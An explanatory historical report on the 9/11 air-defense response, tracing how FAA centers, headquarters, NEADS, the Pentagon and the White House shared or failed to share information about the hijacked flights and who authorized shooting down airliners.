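Two people on board phoned their families. Renee May called her mother at 9:12, and her parents promptly told American. Barbara Olson reached her husband, Ted Olson, the US solicitor general, between 9:16 and 9:26. He tried to call the attorney general but could not get through. In a second call she told him that the plane was flying over houses and that another passenger thought they were heading northeast. The heading might have helped the FAA, because Indianapolis staff had been searching in the wrong direction.

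American 77 flew undetected for 36 minutes. The gap in Indianapolis Center's radar display accounts for less than a quarter of that time, so equipment explains only the start of the problem. The plane's echo reappeared at 9:05 and stayed in Indianapolis's airspace for about six more minutes, but the searchers missed it.

At 9:10 the plane crossed into Washington Center's airspace. Staff there had talked to Indianapolis about the missing flight, but they were not looking for an unlabeled echo and never detected one, according to *The Ghosts of 9-11*, another article on Kara's website. They did not tell the Dulles TRACON what they knew. Herndon asked Dulles at 9:21 to look for unlabeled echoes, but neither Herndon nor headquarters sent that request to all the surrounding Centers.

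At 9:32, the Dulles controllers found a fast-moving radar echo and told Reagan National Airport. Staff at both airports told the Secret Service, but none of them called NEADS. Controllers at Reagan National asked the pilot of an unarmed National Guard cargo plane, which had just taken off for Minnesota, to identify and follow the unknown aircraft. He recognized it as a Boeing 757 and tried to follow it, and at 9:38 he reported that it had apparently hit the Pentagon.

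NEADS learned only by chance that American 77 was missing. Its technicians had called Washington Center to ask about American 11, which Boston Center had wrongly reported as still flying. At 9:34 a Washington Center manager mentioned, "we also lost American 77."

At 9:36 Boston Center called NEADS about an unidentified aircraft six miles southwest of the White House. Boston was an odd source, because its controllers worked in New Hampshire and could not see Washington on their radar. NEADS then called Washington Center, but its staff knew nothing about the aircraft, which had just crashed. In *6.1 FAA Awareness*, the commission's staff inferred that Boston had got the information from FAA headquarters. If so, someone at headquarters knew that an unknown plane was closing in on the White House, and the warning reached the military through a Center hundreds of miles away, one or two minutes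 before the crash.

### United 93

The FAA had good information about United 93 almost from the start. The Cleveland controller was handling sixteen flights when United 93 entered his sector, and was rerouting several planes because of the shutdowns in New York and Boston. At 9:28 he heard what might have been screaming on his frequency, and soon after, someone yelling "Get out of here." He noticed United 93 had dropped about 700 feet and asked other pilots whether they had heard the noise.

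At 9:32 the controller handling United 93 heard a hijacker say there was a bomb on board. He understood the message but replied that it was unreadable and asked the speaker to say it again slowly. He then cleared other planes out of the flight's way.

News about United 93 reached FAA headquarters quickly because headquarters had asked for such reports. At about 9:25, officials there told Herndon to have all its facilities report lost aircraft and unusual radio transmissions. Herndon sent out the request at about 9:31, Cleveland reported a possible bomb on United 93 within minutes, and Herndon told headquarters at 9:34, six minutes after the hijackers attacked. The regional operations center in Chicago, which came before headquarters in the official chain, learned of it five minutes later.

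In a *9-11* essay on this flight, Kara writes that precise information traveled over open lines from Cleveland to Herndon and from Herndon to the operations center at headquarters. He argues that the precision was lost at the next step, when headquarters had to inform the nation's leaders.

At about 9:36, Cleveland asked Herndon whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to contact a nearby military base itself. Herndon replied that people well above them in the FAA had to make that decision and were working on it. Cleveland's managers did as Herndon told them, although Boston's managers had called NEADS an hour earlier without asking anyone.

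Meanwhile, a Herndon manager told headquarters at 9:41 that United 93 had reversed course and was descending. At 9:46 he said the plane was 29 minutes from Washington, and two minutes later that it was on course for the city. At 9:49, thirteen minutes after Cleveland's question, he asked headquarters whether they wanted to think about scrambling aircraft.

The person at the other end did not know. That person had just explained that colleagues were pulling "Jeff" away to talk about United 93, probably meaning Jeff Griffith, the FAA's deputy director for air traffic. The Herndon manager said it was "a decision somebody's gonna have to make probably in the next ten minutes". The person replied that everybody had just left the room.

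The FAA's senior people may have gone to join a videoconference that Richard Clarke ran from the White House Situation Room. *8.1 FAA Awareness*, the monograph's chapter on United 93, includes a later note that the timing fits with Garvey and her staff joining it. If so, they were joining the government's main discussion of the crisis when a subordinate needed an answer from them. At 9:53 headquarters told Herndon that the deputy director was talking to Belger about scrambling aircraft. No request for aircraft came, and United 93 crashed ten minutes later.

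Cleveland Center's military liaison called NEADS about United 93 at 10:07. He did not know it had crashed and gave its last known position, so NEADS technicians began searching for it. Washington Center told them at 10:15 that it was down. At about the same time, people at FAA headquarters were still passing on a report that it was 20 minutes from Washington, according to the tapes Kara used for his *9-11* essay on the open line from Herndon. He thinks the information came from a display that showed the plane's planned route instead of its radar position.

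According to *8.1 FAA Awareness*, the 10:07 call was the first notice about United 93 to the military "at any level". According to the commission's final report, the Pentagon's NMCC learned of the hijacking at about 10:03 from the White House, which had heard from the Secret Service, which had its own contacts at the FAA. The final report is probably right, although the commission gave times from the NMCC's call a three-minute margin. The discrepancy made no difference to the air defenders. At 10:07, NORAD's representative on the NMCC's call still said that NORAD had no indication of a hijacked plane heading for Washington.

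### Stopping the traffic

While headquarters hesitated over fighters, other FAA staff were shutting down air traffic on their own initiative. Boston Center stopped departures from the airports under its control just after the second crash. At 9:05 New York Center closed its airspace, so planes could not take off, land or fly through it. At about 9:25 a manager at Herndon asked headquarters whether it wanted a "nationwide ground stop", which would keep every plane that had not yet taken off on the ground. Herndon ordered the stop while executives were still discussing it.

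Ben Sliney, Herndon's national operations manager, told the commission he gave that order because the FAA could not find American 77, there were reports that hijackers might have taken other planes, and he believed the attacks would continue. He thought he had the authority, and he wanted to limit further damage.

The ground stop came too late to affect the four hijacked planes. United 93, the last of them to take off, had already been in the air for 43 minutes.

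At 9:42 Herndon's staff learned from television news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Sliney then ordered every FAA facility to tell all airborne planes to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order, and the commission does not describe him asking headquarters first. About 4,500 commercial and private aircraft landed without incident. The commission praised Herndon's managers for the decision and the FAA's staff for carrying it out "flawlessly".

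Herndon could clear the sky over the whole country on its own authority, but it told Cleveland to wait for a decision about fighters. There was some logic to this. Herndon managed traffic volume every day, and an unnecessary order to land would have caused a lot of disruption but probably little harm. Under the written procedure, requests for fighters had to come from headquarters. Boston's managers had worked under the same procedure, though, and had called NEADS anyway.

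### Was headquarters to blame?

John Farmer, the commission's senior counsel, led the staff who investigated the FAA and NORAD. His book *The Ground Truth* called the FAA's failure to tell the military about United 93 "quite simply, the greatest institutional failure on 9/11", according to 911plus' *9/11/2001*. He thought the FAA was more open to criticism over United 93 than over United 175. The attacks had been going on for well over an hour, and the FAA had almost 30 minutes to pass on what it knew.

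The 9/11 Commission sounds more forgiving. It wrote that the true picture of the morning did not reflect discredit on "the operational personnel at NEADS or FAA facilities", and it went on to praise controllers, facility managers and managers at Herndon. It did not praise the executives at headquarters, and it said that none of them requested military help for United 93 or gave the military any of the information they had. The two judgments are about different people, so it is possible to accept both.

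The FAA defended itself in a news release after the commission's staff presented their findings in June 2004. AVweb's *FAA Responds to 9/11 Report* quotes the agency as saying that its actions showed "the urgency and initiative of many employees who were acting under intense pressure". Using phrases from the staff's findings, the FAA also said that it had faced a situation it had "never encountered or trained against" and that nobody involved had "perfect information".

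This reply is partly fair, since the FAA had never dealt with several hijackings at once and its staff had to sort through a growing number of false reports. But the employees who showed initiative were mostly in Boston and Herndon, and their actions do not account for what headquarters did. Headquarters did not need perfect information to call the Pentagon. By 9:34 its staff knew that a plane might have a bomb on board and that two others had hit the World Trade Center. By 9:46 they knew that United 93 was heading for Washington and roughly when it would arrive.

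The lack of a practiced link to the Pentagon is a better excuse, but only a partial one. At about 9:00 the senior operations officer at the National Military Command Center had called the FAA's operations center and learned about the hijacking of American 11, though neither side brought up sending fighters. The call showed that the two offices could reach each other by phone, so the FAA could have called back about United 93.

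Nobody can really test whether this was the "greatest" failure of the day. The evidence for the narrower charge is strong because it comes from recordings of the calls between Herndon and headquarters. However, most of the people who have interpreted those recordings did so as one team. Farmer, Azzarello and Kara worked together on the monograph and also did much of the work behind the commission's own account. Whether a request for fighters at 9:36 would have changed anything depends on what the fighters could have done.

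Headquarters had also not called the Pentagon about American 11 earlier that morning, although it knew about the hijacking more than fourteen minutes before the crash. That mattered less because Boston's managers called NEADS themselves. With United 93, Cleveland's managers waited for an answer from headquarters, and their liaison called NEADS only after the plane had crashed.

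## Why did commanders and national leaders work from false or missing information?

NEADS launched five fighters during the attacks. As Jones points out, all five took off to find American 11, which had crashed before the first of them left the ground. The last three took off more than 40 minutes after the crash because the FAA had told NEADS that the plane was still flying.

National leaders knew even less. At a school in Sarasota, Florida, adviser Karl Rove told President George W. Bush that a small twin-engine plane had hit the World Trade Center, and Bush assumed that the pilot had made a mistake. At 8:55 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told him by phone that the plane was a commercial aircraft and that she knew nothing more. By then, FAA headquarters had known about a possible hijacking for 23 minutes. Most federal agencies learned of the crash from CNN, according to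 the 9/11 Commission. Between 9:15 and 9:30, nobody traveling with Bush knew of any other hijacked or missing planes, and as far as the commission could determine, nobody with him was in contact with the Pentagon.

### The Otis fighters

Boston Center's early call to the FAA facility on Cape Cod let the alert pilots at Otis start preparing before NEADS ordered them to. Jones describes how this happened, which the commission's final report does not discuss. Tim Spence, a supervisor at the facility, had no authority to launch fighters, but he phoned the Otis tower and the base's operations desk and told the desk to expect an order. Duffy was near the desk and radioed the other alert pilot, Major Daniel Nash, to suit up. When NEADS ordered them to battle stations at 8:41, they were already halfway to their jets. Marr later estimated that his decision to put them on battle stations saved about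 three minutes.

When NEADS ordered the launch at 8:46, its staff did not know where the hijacked plane was. "I need a direction, a destination," said the officer directing the fighters. Arnold and Marr sent them toward Whiskey 105, a block of military airspace over the Atlantic that runs from south of Martha's Vineyard nearly to New York City. The pilots could wait there for the plane's position without flying through the traffic around New York's airports.

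The fighters took off at 8:53. A little over three minutes later, Boston Center told Duffy that American 11 had hit the World Trade Center. He asked NEADS what his mission was now and learned that it was "holding". Major Kevin Nasypany, the mission crew commander at NEADS, had no target to give him, so he kept the fighters waiting off the Long Island coast.

Arnold and Marr later described the plan differently. Arnold said the pilots' only order from his headquarters was to hold over the water until they received further instructions. Marr said Nasypany had the discretion to send them straight to New York. The difference probably mattered little before 9:03, since nobody at NEADS knew a second plane was coming.

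The fighters were south of Long Island when United 175 hit the South Tower. By 9:08 Nasypany had decided they should be over Manhattan in case there were more attacks. "At least we got some kind of play," he said. The FAA cleared the airspace, and at 9:13 the fighters left their holding pattern, about 115 miles from the city. They arrived at 9:25 and began a combat air patrol, circling over the city to protect it.

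The 9/11 Commission's final report has the fighters circling off the coast from 9:09 to 9:13, while an earlier staff statement has them starting at 9:08. The circling took only four or five of the 32 minutes between takeoff and their arrival over Manhattan. The pilots spent most of the rest flying to the holding area and then to New York.

Over the city, Duffy and Nash took turns identifying aircraft and refueling. Duffy later estimated that they had intercepted 50 or more aircraft. Most of the requests they received were about police and emergency helicopters.

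Six other F-15s from Otis had taken off on a training flight just after Duffy and Nash, but they were unarmed, and their squadron commander ordered them back. At about 10:20 NEADS told Otis to get every fighter into the air. Two of the six needed repairs, and the base had to refuel the other four and arm at least some of them.

### The false report about American 11

New York Center's controllers lost American 11's radar echo at about the time it crashed, but some did not connect the loss with the fire at the World Trade Center. They thought the radar might have failed or the plane might have landed at Kennedy airport. The first radio reports described a commuter plane. Boston Center told NEADS that the plane that hit the tower was possibly a 737, smaller than American 11's 767. At 8:56 the FAA told NEADS that it could not confirm that American 11 had crashed.

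According to the 9/11 Commission, American Airlines headquarters knew by 9:16 that American 11 had hit the tower. The news apparently had not reached Boston Center, which told NEADS at 9:21 that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington. The caller said another aircraft had evidently hit the tower. The caller had not found American 11 on radar and only assumed it was somewhere over New Jersey or farther south. The NEADS technician asked more than once whether American 11 was really the hijacked plane.

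Boston Center had heard from FAA headquarters that American 11 was still airborne and heading toward Washington, but the commission could not identify the original source of this false report. One guess is that someone confused American 11 with the missing American 77, since Herndon and American Airlines had discussed both flights in the same conversation a few minutes earlier.

The report was easy to believe at NEADS because its technicians had never found American 11 on their scopes and so had not seen it disappear. They also had good reason to expect more attacks. Within about two minutes, Nasypany decided to launch the Langley fighters. He could have waited for the FAA to confirm the report, but waiting was also risky because NEADS had already learned of two hijackings too late to do anything about them.

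The false report that American 11 was still airborne sounded more certain than it was by the time it reached the Pentagon. At about 9:30, an officer at the NMCC told a conference call that the plane had just been confirmed airborne and heading for Washington. NORAD's representative on the call also confirmed it, but NORAD was only relaying what the FAA had told NEADS, so the second confirmation added no evidence. The FAA was not on the call to correct either of them.

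At 9:39 NORAD told the Pentagon that its latest information was about a possible hijacked aircraft "taking off out of JFK en route to Washington D.C.," but no such flight existed. This may have been a garbled version of reports about American 11, since Boston's controllers had thought its hijackers might be heading for Kennedy.

Because of the false report, NEADS sent fighters after a plane that did not exist, and its staff spent time searching for it as American 77 approached Washington from the west. But NEADS had no true report about American 77 to act on instead. The search also led the staff to call Washington Center, and they learned from that call that American 77 was missing. The report also prompted NEADS to launch the Langley fighters, which Marr's staff had so far refused to do.

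### The Langley fighters

Right after the second crash in New York, Nasypany wanted to launch the two alert F-16s at Langley and send them to the city with the Otis pair. The officers in the battle cab, the glassed-in command room above the operations floor, told him to order them only to battle stations, which he did at 9:09. According to Jones, Marr had just four armed fighters to defend about a quarter of the country. If all four flew at once, they would run out of fuel at about the same time, and NEADS had not yet found a tanker for the Otis pair.

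The report about American 11 changed Marr's mind. Nasypany proposed using the Langley fighters as a barrier between the plane and Washington, and sending the Otis fighters south to chase it. Marr agreed to the first proposal and rejected the second. Langley received the order at 9:24, and the fighters were airborne at 9:30.

An officer in the battle cab also ordered Langley to send a third F-16, an order Jones calls unprecedented. Captain Craig Borgstrom, the supervisor of flying, flew the jet, which was armed only with its gun. He later recalled that the three pilots had "no mission on takeoff".

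NEADS had ordered the fighters to fly almost due north, on a heading of 010 degrees, toward the Baltimore area. They flew east over the ocean instead. The 9/11 Commission found three reasons:

- A normal scramble order gives the target's location and distance. This one gave neither.
- A generic flight plan, written to get fighters up and out of the local airspace quickly, led the pilots to think they had orders to fly due east for 60 miles ("090 for 60").
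- The lead pilot and the local FAA controller wrongly assumed that the flight plan replaced the original order.

The flight plan made sense on an ordinary day. Taking off toward the ocean got the fighters to altitude quickly and kept them away from heavy traffic at nearby airports, and the Langley tower staff who entered it did not know of any more hijackings. Major Dean Eckmann, the lead pilot, later estimated that they had flown 45 miles east before FAA controllers turned them north, but the radar track showed 69 nautical miles.

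NEADS was slow to correct the mistake, partly because its staff did not share what they knew. Within a few minutes of takeoff, the staff directing the fighters noticed that the planes were off course and asked a Navy controller to redirect them toward Baltimore. Nasypany apparently did not know this. When Boston Center reported an unidentified aircraft near the White House at 9:36, he took control of the airspace from the FAA, ordered the fighters to the White House, and was surprised to find them over the ocean. He said, "I don't care how many windows you break," which he later explained was an instruction to fly supersonic.

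Nasypany's staff could not carry out the order right away. They had to relay instructions to Eckmann through another aircraft, and someone mixed up the coordinates. They did not speak to Eckmann directly until several minutes after Nasypany had taken over the airspace.

American 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37:46, when the Langley fighters were about 150 miles away. Langley is roughly 130 miles from the Pentagon, so after eight minutes of flying the fighters were farther from the Pentagon than when they took off.

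NEADS technicians had found a radar echo near Washington and then lost it. Nasypany still hoped to intercept the plane until NEADS learned from CNN, at about 9:49, that it had hit the Pentagon. The Langley fighters reached Washington at about 10:00, and a few minutes later NEADS asked Eckmann to confirm that smoke was coming from the building.

### Delta 1989

The suspicion that Delta Air Lines Flight 1989 had been hijacked began with a sensible inference by Boston Center's managers. Both planes that hit the World Trade Center were Boeing 767s that had left Boston's Logan airport on transcontinental flights, and a hijacker had said "we have some planes". Delta 1989 was also a 767 and had left Logan at about the same time. The 9/11 Commission says it was going to Las Vegas, while Jones says Los Angeles, but either way it carried fuel for a long trip.

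At 9:19 the FAA's New England regional office asked Herndon to have Cleveland Center advise the Delta crew to increase cockpit security. At 9:41 Boston Center told NEADS that hijackers might have taken the plane. NEADS told Cleveland Center to watch it, and Herndon and FAA headquarters watched it too.

The plane changed course, which might have looked suspicious to NEADS, but Jones explains that controllers had told the crew to turn to avoid United 93, which had actually been hijacked. The FAA's controllers knew about United 93, but NEADS did not.

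The staff monograph in the Rutgers Law Review (2011) covers the episode in a chapter called "Another Mistaken Report". The title is accurate but a little unfair to Boston's managers. They had almost no evidence about this particular plane and were wrong about it, but the hijackers had chosen transcontinental flights, and the managers were right to suspect more hijackings.

NEADS did everything for Delta 1989 that its checklists required for a hijacking. Its staff gave the plane a special tracking designation and forwarded its position to Cheyenne Mountain. They did neither for the four planes that were actually hijacked. They could do both for Delta 1989 because its crew had left the transponder on.

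Nasypany also needed fighters. His alert planes were over New York or on their way to Washington, and Delta 1989 was heading toward Chicago, where an obvious target was the Sears Tower. He and his staff began phoning Air National Guard bases that had no alert role:

- Selfridge, in Michigan, offered two F-16s that were already in the air on a training mission, but they had used up their ammunition.
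- Toledo, in Ohio, promised two F-16s, which took off at 10:17.
- Duluth, in Minnesota, had none available.
- NORAD's western sector agreed to send up two armed fighters from Fargo, in North Dakota.

He soon had offers from other bases too, but no answer from the battle cab about what the pilots should do if the plane turned out to be hijacked.

Shortly before 10:07, a member of the NEADS identification team called Cleveland Center to say that fighters were on their way to Delta 1989. The person who answered told her that the flight had not been hijacked and was landing in Cleveland as a precaution.

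Delta 1989 took up NEADS' attention for more than twenty minutes but did not draw any alert fighters away from New York or Washington. It is unclear what else the staff would have done with that time, since they did not know about United 93.

NEADS could have learned about United 93 during its phone calls with Cleveland Center. NEADS had contacted the Center about Delta 1989, and Cleveland's staff later asked which fighters would intercept that flight and how long they would take. Meanwhile, Cleveland's controllers were tracking United 93, and its managers were waiting for FAA headquarters to decide whether to ask for fighters. Nobody at Cleveland told NEADS about United 93 until 10:07. Neither Jones nor the commission explains why. The staff who spoke to NEADS may not have been following United 93, or they may have assumed that NEADS already knew.

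At 10:07, Cleveland's military liaison asked whether NEADS could redirect the Selfridge and Toledo fighters to United 93's last known position. NEADS had sought those fighters to intercept the wrong plane. They might have been sent to United 93 instead, but it had crashed four minutes earlier.

Seconds before that call, a NORAD unit in Canada had reported a possible hijacking of a Canadian airliner, perhaps from Montreal, that might be heading for Washington. Marr at first wanted to send fighters from Syracuse after it. The report was also a false alarm, but it reached NEADS in much the same way as the true report about United 93.

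### The exercise

NORAD had scheduled an exercise called Vigilant Guardian for that week, and NEADS staff expected their part of the day's training to start at 9:00. According to Jones, it was on hold because of a Russian exercise involving Bear bombers.

The Vigilant Guardian exercise could have slowed the response if people had mistaken the hijacking for part of it. The technician who took Boston Center's first call asked whether the hijacking was part of an exercise, and the tapes show that he was told at once that it was not. He then contacted Major Dawne Deskins, who was in the battle cab for the exercise. She came down to the operations floor, confirmed with him that the hijacking was real, and took over the call. Marr also checked that it was real before he ordered the Otis pilots to battle stations.

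NEADS gave that order at 8:41:32, three minutes and 40 seconds after Boston reached it. Questions about the exercise can account for only some of that time, because part of it was spent explaining the situation and trying to get the plane's position. After Marr called the Continental Region's headquarters in Florida, Lieutenant Colonel Randy Morris, its deputy director of fighter operations, suspended the exercise.

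The question came up several more times because each person who heard the news wondered whether exercise planners had invented it. Even after the second crash, NEADS staff kept telling people on the phone that the events were real. By then this was probably more a precaution than a sign of doubt, since some of them had just watched United 175 hit the South Tower on CNN.

The exercise helped in one respect, because people were already at their posts. The NEADS battle cab was fully staffed, and a briefing there was ending. NORAD's battle staff was in place at Cheyenne Mountain, partly for Vigilant Guardian and partly for a separate operation called Northern Denial. When Arnold called to say he was launching the Otis fighters, an officer there told him to go ahead and said NORAD would get the clearances from the Pentagon.

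Jones does not estimate how many minutes this saved, which would be hard to do. The extra staff probably made the first launch a little faster. They could help much less with the later hijackings, because the people in the battle cab and at Cheyenne Mountain knew no more about American 77 or United 93 than the technicians did. The exercise also cannot explain why the FAA did not tell them.

### Three conferences

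The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each opened its own conference call within about ten minutes of one another. The 9/11 Commission concluded that none of the calls meaningfully coordinated the FAA's response with the military's because, at least before 10:00, none included the right officials from both.

| Conference | Started | Run by | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA hijacking teleconference | About 9:20 | Security staff at FAA headquarters | The military, except for occasional monitoring |
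| White House video teleconference | 9:25 | Richard Clarke, in the Situation Room | The Defense Department staff who were managing the response |
| Pentagon conference call | 9:29, resumed as the air threat conference at 9:37 | The NMCC's deputy director for operations | The FAA, until 10:17 |

The FAA's teleconference nominally included the Defense Department. The NMCC officer assigned to it listened only occasionally because the call provided little useful information and he had other important work. The FAA manager who ran it remembered the military taking part only briefly before the Pentagon was hit. Belger, Garvey's acting deputy, was frustrated to learn later that morning that the military had not been on the line.

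The White House conference included more senior officials but started slowly. According to logs, it began at 9:25, but the commission was not sure it was fully under way before American 77 hit the Pentagon. The FAA and the CIA joined at 9:40. Participants first discussed the physical security of the president, the White House and federal agencies, and then someone reported that a plane had hit the Pentagon. The commission found no evidence that anyone on the call had known beforehand that American 77 was heading for Washington.

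Garvey, Belger and other senior FAA officials joined the White House video teleconference at various times. The commission could not establish who represented the Defense Department, but found that in the first hour none of the department's participants was involved in managing the crisis. Nobody passed information from the teleconference to the National Military Command Center during that hour. A witness described the White House and Pentagon conferences as "competing venues for command and control and decisionmaking".

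The Pentagon's conference mattered most for the fighters because NORAD took part in it. At 9:29 the deputy director for operations opened a "significant event" conference, a general-purpose emergency call, and summarized what he knew. Someone asked the FAA for an update, but the line was silent because the operators had not added it to the call.

The deputy director then switched to an air threat conference, which is meant for a possible attack from the air. The first call ended at about 9:34, and the new one began at about 9:37 and lasted more than eight hours. At 9:39, speaking from the Pentagon, which a plane had just hit, he said that an air attack on North America might be in progress and asked NORAD what was happening. NORAD had conflicting reports.

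The National Military Command Center reached the FAA by phone at about 9:00. Its operators later kept trying to add the agency to the air threat conference call, but they had equipment problems and could not find secure phone numbers. NORAD asked three times before 10:03 whether the FAA was on the line.

The FAA's representative joined the Pentagon's conference at 10:17, 48 minutes after it first opened. This person was not responsible for hijackings or familiar with them, could not reach the FAA's decision-makers, and lacked the information its senior officials had. The commission does not say who at the FAA chose the representative. Garvey and Belger could have answered NORAD's questions or found someone who could, but they were in the White House conference.

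The effect of these gaps is clearest at 9:48, when someone in the White House's underground shelter asked on the Pentagon conference call whether there were signs of another hijacked plane. The deputy director mentioned Delta 1989, which NORAD had briefed him on four minutes earlier, and said it would be the fourth possible hijacking. That plane was in no danger. At 9:46, Herndon had told FAA headquarters that United 93 was 29 minutes from Washington, but the deputy director did not have that information.

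At 9:46 Pentagon staff were still trying to find Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld and General Richard Myers, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chairman was out of the country. Rumsfeld had gone to the parking lot to help with the rescue after the Pentagon was hit. He then went back to his office and on to another room in the building, where he joined the White House video conference. Myers joined the air threat conference shortly before 10:00 and Rumsfeld shortly before 10:30.

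Technical trouble is only part of the explanation. The commission found no evidence that NORAD's top commanders in Florida or Cheyenne Mountain contacted their counterparts at FAA headquarters to work out a common response. They relied on the air threat conference, though they knew the FAA had not answered. At lower levels, Boston Center and NEADS had been talking directly since 8:37.

### The Secret Service's line to the FAA

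The Secret Service, which protects the president, the vice president and the White House, had its own ways of getting information from the FAA. At 9:33 a tower supervisor at Reagan National Airport told the Secret Service's operations center by hotline that an aircraft was "coming at you and not talking with us". According to the 9/11 Commission, this was the first specific warning the Secret Service had received of a danger to the White House.

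The officer who took the call was about to push the alert button when the tower reported that the plane was turning south, away from the White House. The plane was American 77, and it soon began circling back. Just before 9:36 the Secret Service ordered agents to evacuate Vice President Dick Cheney, and he was in the tunnel to the underground shelter by 9:37. The hotline gave the Secret Service enough time to move him out of his office. NEADS learned of the same plane at 9:36, through Boston.

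The Secret Service was getting information about United 93 directly from the FAA. At 10:02 the Secret Service began telling staff in the shelter that a plane, presumably hijacked, was heading for Washington. The White House told the NMCC at about 10:03, almost half an hour after FAA headquarters had learned of the hijacking.

This route worked because the Secret Service had people talking to the FAA, and the shelter had people on the Pentagon's call. The Secret Service wanted the information to protect the White House. Nobody had planned for the FAA to warn the military this way, but the military learned about United 93 as a result. The Secret Service also went outside the military's chain of command to ask for fighters from Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland.

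United 93 had already crashed when a military aide told Cheney, between 10:10 and 10:15, that it was 80 miles away. A few minutes later the aide told him it was 60 miles away. Cheney authorized fighters to engage it both times. Like Kara, the commission suspected that the FAA was relying on a display of the plane's projected path, which continued toward the capital after the crash.

United 93 crashed 125 miles from Washington at 10:03. Herndon told FAA headquarters at 10:08 about a report of black smoke near the plane's last position, and by 10:17 Herndon had concluded that the plane was down. The people in the shelter had no direct line to Herndon, and they were still receiving updates on the plane several minutes after it crashed.

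## Who authorized shooting down airliners, and did the order reach the pilots?

Between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Cheney told a military aide that fighters could engage an incoming airliner. The plane, United 93, had crashed at least seven minutes earlier. His permission reached NEADS at 10:31, but officers there did not pass it on to the pilots circling over New York and Washington. Soon afterward, other pilots took off from Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland with much looser instructions, which their general had received by phone from the Secret Service.

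An order to use force normally goes from the president to the secretary of defense, and then to the combatant commander in charge of the forces, who for NORAD's fighters was General Ralph Eberhart. The vice president is not in this chain. The Joint Chiefs' standing rules in 2001 also recognized the "duly deputized alternates or successors" of the president and the secretary, but Bush was alive and taking calls. Cheney could pass on Bush's decision, but he had no power to make one himself.

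A document giving the president this power was hard to find. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, a preliminary staff paper, Commissioner Richard Ben-Veniste asked for one in August 2003. A Pentagon lawyer knew of nothing granting the power in the federal law on the armed forces. The commission's general counsel thought National Security Council papers were the most likely place to find such a document, and two staff members thought the power came with being commander in chief.

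The staff also read NORAD's rules and suspected that Eberhart might already have had some authority. Even in peacetime he could declare a force "hostile" and order his pilots to engage it, and the definition of a hostile force covered terrorists who had committed a hostile act. The rules seem to have been written with an attack from abroad in mind, but they did not exclude one from within. Probably no one in uniform read them this way on the morning of the attacks, since officers understood that an order to destroy an airliner had to come from the president or the secretary. At 9:40 Pentagon staff noted that Eberhart was not declaring an air defense event, because the FAA's reports conflicted.

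### Cheney's decision

Cheney said yes both times the aide asked for permission to engage the plane, first when it was supposedly 80 miles away and again at 60. His chief of staff, Lewis "Scooter" Libby, later said that Cheney decided "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing".

Joshua Bolten, the White House deputy chief of staff, was at the same table. After what he called "a quiet moment", he suggested that Cheney call Bush and confirm the order. Bolten told the 9/11 Commission that he wanted to make sure the president knew about the order. He had not heard any earlier discussion of the subject with Bush.

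The White House switchboard logged a two-minute call from Cheney to Bush at 10:18. Ari Fleischer, the president's press secretary, was taking notes on Air Force One, and at 10:20 he wrote that Bush said he had authorized a shootdown if necessary. Fleischer's note appears to be the earliest written record of an authorization by Bush.

Nobody therefore disputes that Bush had approved the order by 10:20. The dispute is about whether he had approved it before Cheney gave it.

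### Had Bush already agreed?

Bush and Cheney answered the commissioners' questions together in the Oval Office on April 29, 2004. Philip Zelikow, the commission's executive director, drafted a memorandum of the meeting, *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States* (2004), from notes that were not verbatim. The government declassified it in 2022. According to the memorandum, Cheney remembered three calls with Bush on the morning of September 11: from his office, from the tunnel leading to the shelter, and from the shelter soon after he arrived.

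Cheney said the conversation in the tunnel was general and that Bush told him to do what he needed to do. In the third call, Cheney raised the rules of engagement for the fighters that the Air Force was trying to put over Washington, and Bush authorized them to shoot. Cheney thought this call was before 10:00.

Bush also remembered such a conversation. It reminded him of training to shoot down planes in the Texas Air National Guard, and he thought about how a pilot would feel if ordered to fire on a US airliner. When commissioners pressed the two men on the timing, Bush said, "Look, he didn't give orders without my permission."

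Bush's and Cheney's accounts agree on the substance but not quite on where Bush was. Bush wasn't sure whether they had discussed shootdown authority while he was on Air Force One, on the tarmac or on the stairs up to the plane. Air Force One took off at about 9:54. According to notes by Cheney's wife, Lynne, Cheney was still in the tunnel on the phone with the president at 9:55. The two accounts are consistent if Bush was already in the air. If he was on the tarmac or the stairs, he was probably remembering the tunnel call, and Cheney said they had not discussed shooting during that call.

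Two other people supported the account of an earlier call. Condoleezza Rice, who sat next to Cheney, recalled hearing him tell Bush that the patrols were up and that "they're going to want to know what to do", and then say, "Yes sir." She thought this was a few minutes, perhaps five, after they entered the room. Cheney's military aide believed the two men spoke just after Cheney came in, but he did not hear what they said. The words Rice recalled would also fit the 10:18 call, though she placed the conversation much earlier.

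The commission found no document that mentions the earlier call. Its staff checked the switchboard's phone logs, the tape of the Pentagon's air threat conference, and logs kept by the Secret Service and the White House Military Office. They also checked the notes that Libby, Lynne Cheney and Fleischer took that morning, none of which mention a shootdown call at that time.

A gap in the phone logs is weak evidence that a call didn't happen. The 9/11 Commission cites notes and recollections, not a switchboard entry, for Cheney's call from the tunnel, yet nobody doubts that call took place. The lack of any mention of the president's permission in the notes taken around Cheney is stronger evidence. Libby, who sat beside Cheney, and Lynne Cheney both recorded the requests to engage a plane and Cheney's answers. If they had heard him get the president's permission a few minutes earlier, it is odd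 that neither wrote that down too.

According to notes from the White House video conference, participants discussed the need for rules of engagement at about 10:03, and Richard Clarke reported that they were asking the president for authority to shoot down aircraft. They received confirmation at 10:25. Clarke was in a different room from Cheney, so he may not have known about a call that had just ended. But his remark suggests that Bush's approval was not yet widely known among the people managing the crisis when United 93 crashed.

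Half an hour later, Rumsfeld wanted to raise the armed forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Cheney agreed but told him to take it to the president. In a *9-11* essay on the Pentagon's conference call, Miles Kara finds it odd that Cheney deferred to Bush on this and not on shooting down airliners. Anthony Summers and Robbyn Swan argue instead that Cheney would have felt the same need for Bush's authority to fire. Neither inference is strong evidence, because Cheney could take a few minutes to consult Bush about the alert level but not about a plane he believed was 80 miles away.

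The commission "purposely did not reach a conclusion," one member told Vanity Fair (2004) anonymously, adding that the commissioners did not want to say that the president and vice president were lying to them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets*, Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice chair, told reporters that there was "no documentary evidence" and that the only evidence was what the two men had said. His statement omits Rice's account, though hers may carry less weight because she was a close colleague of both men and gave it more than two years later.

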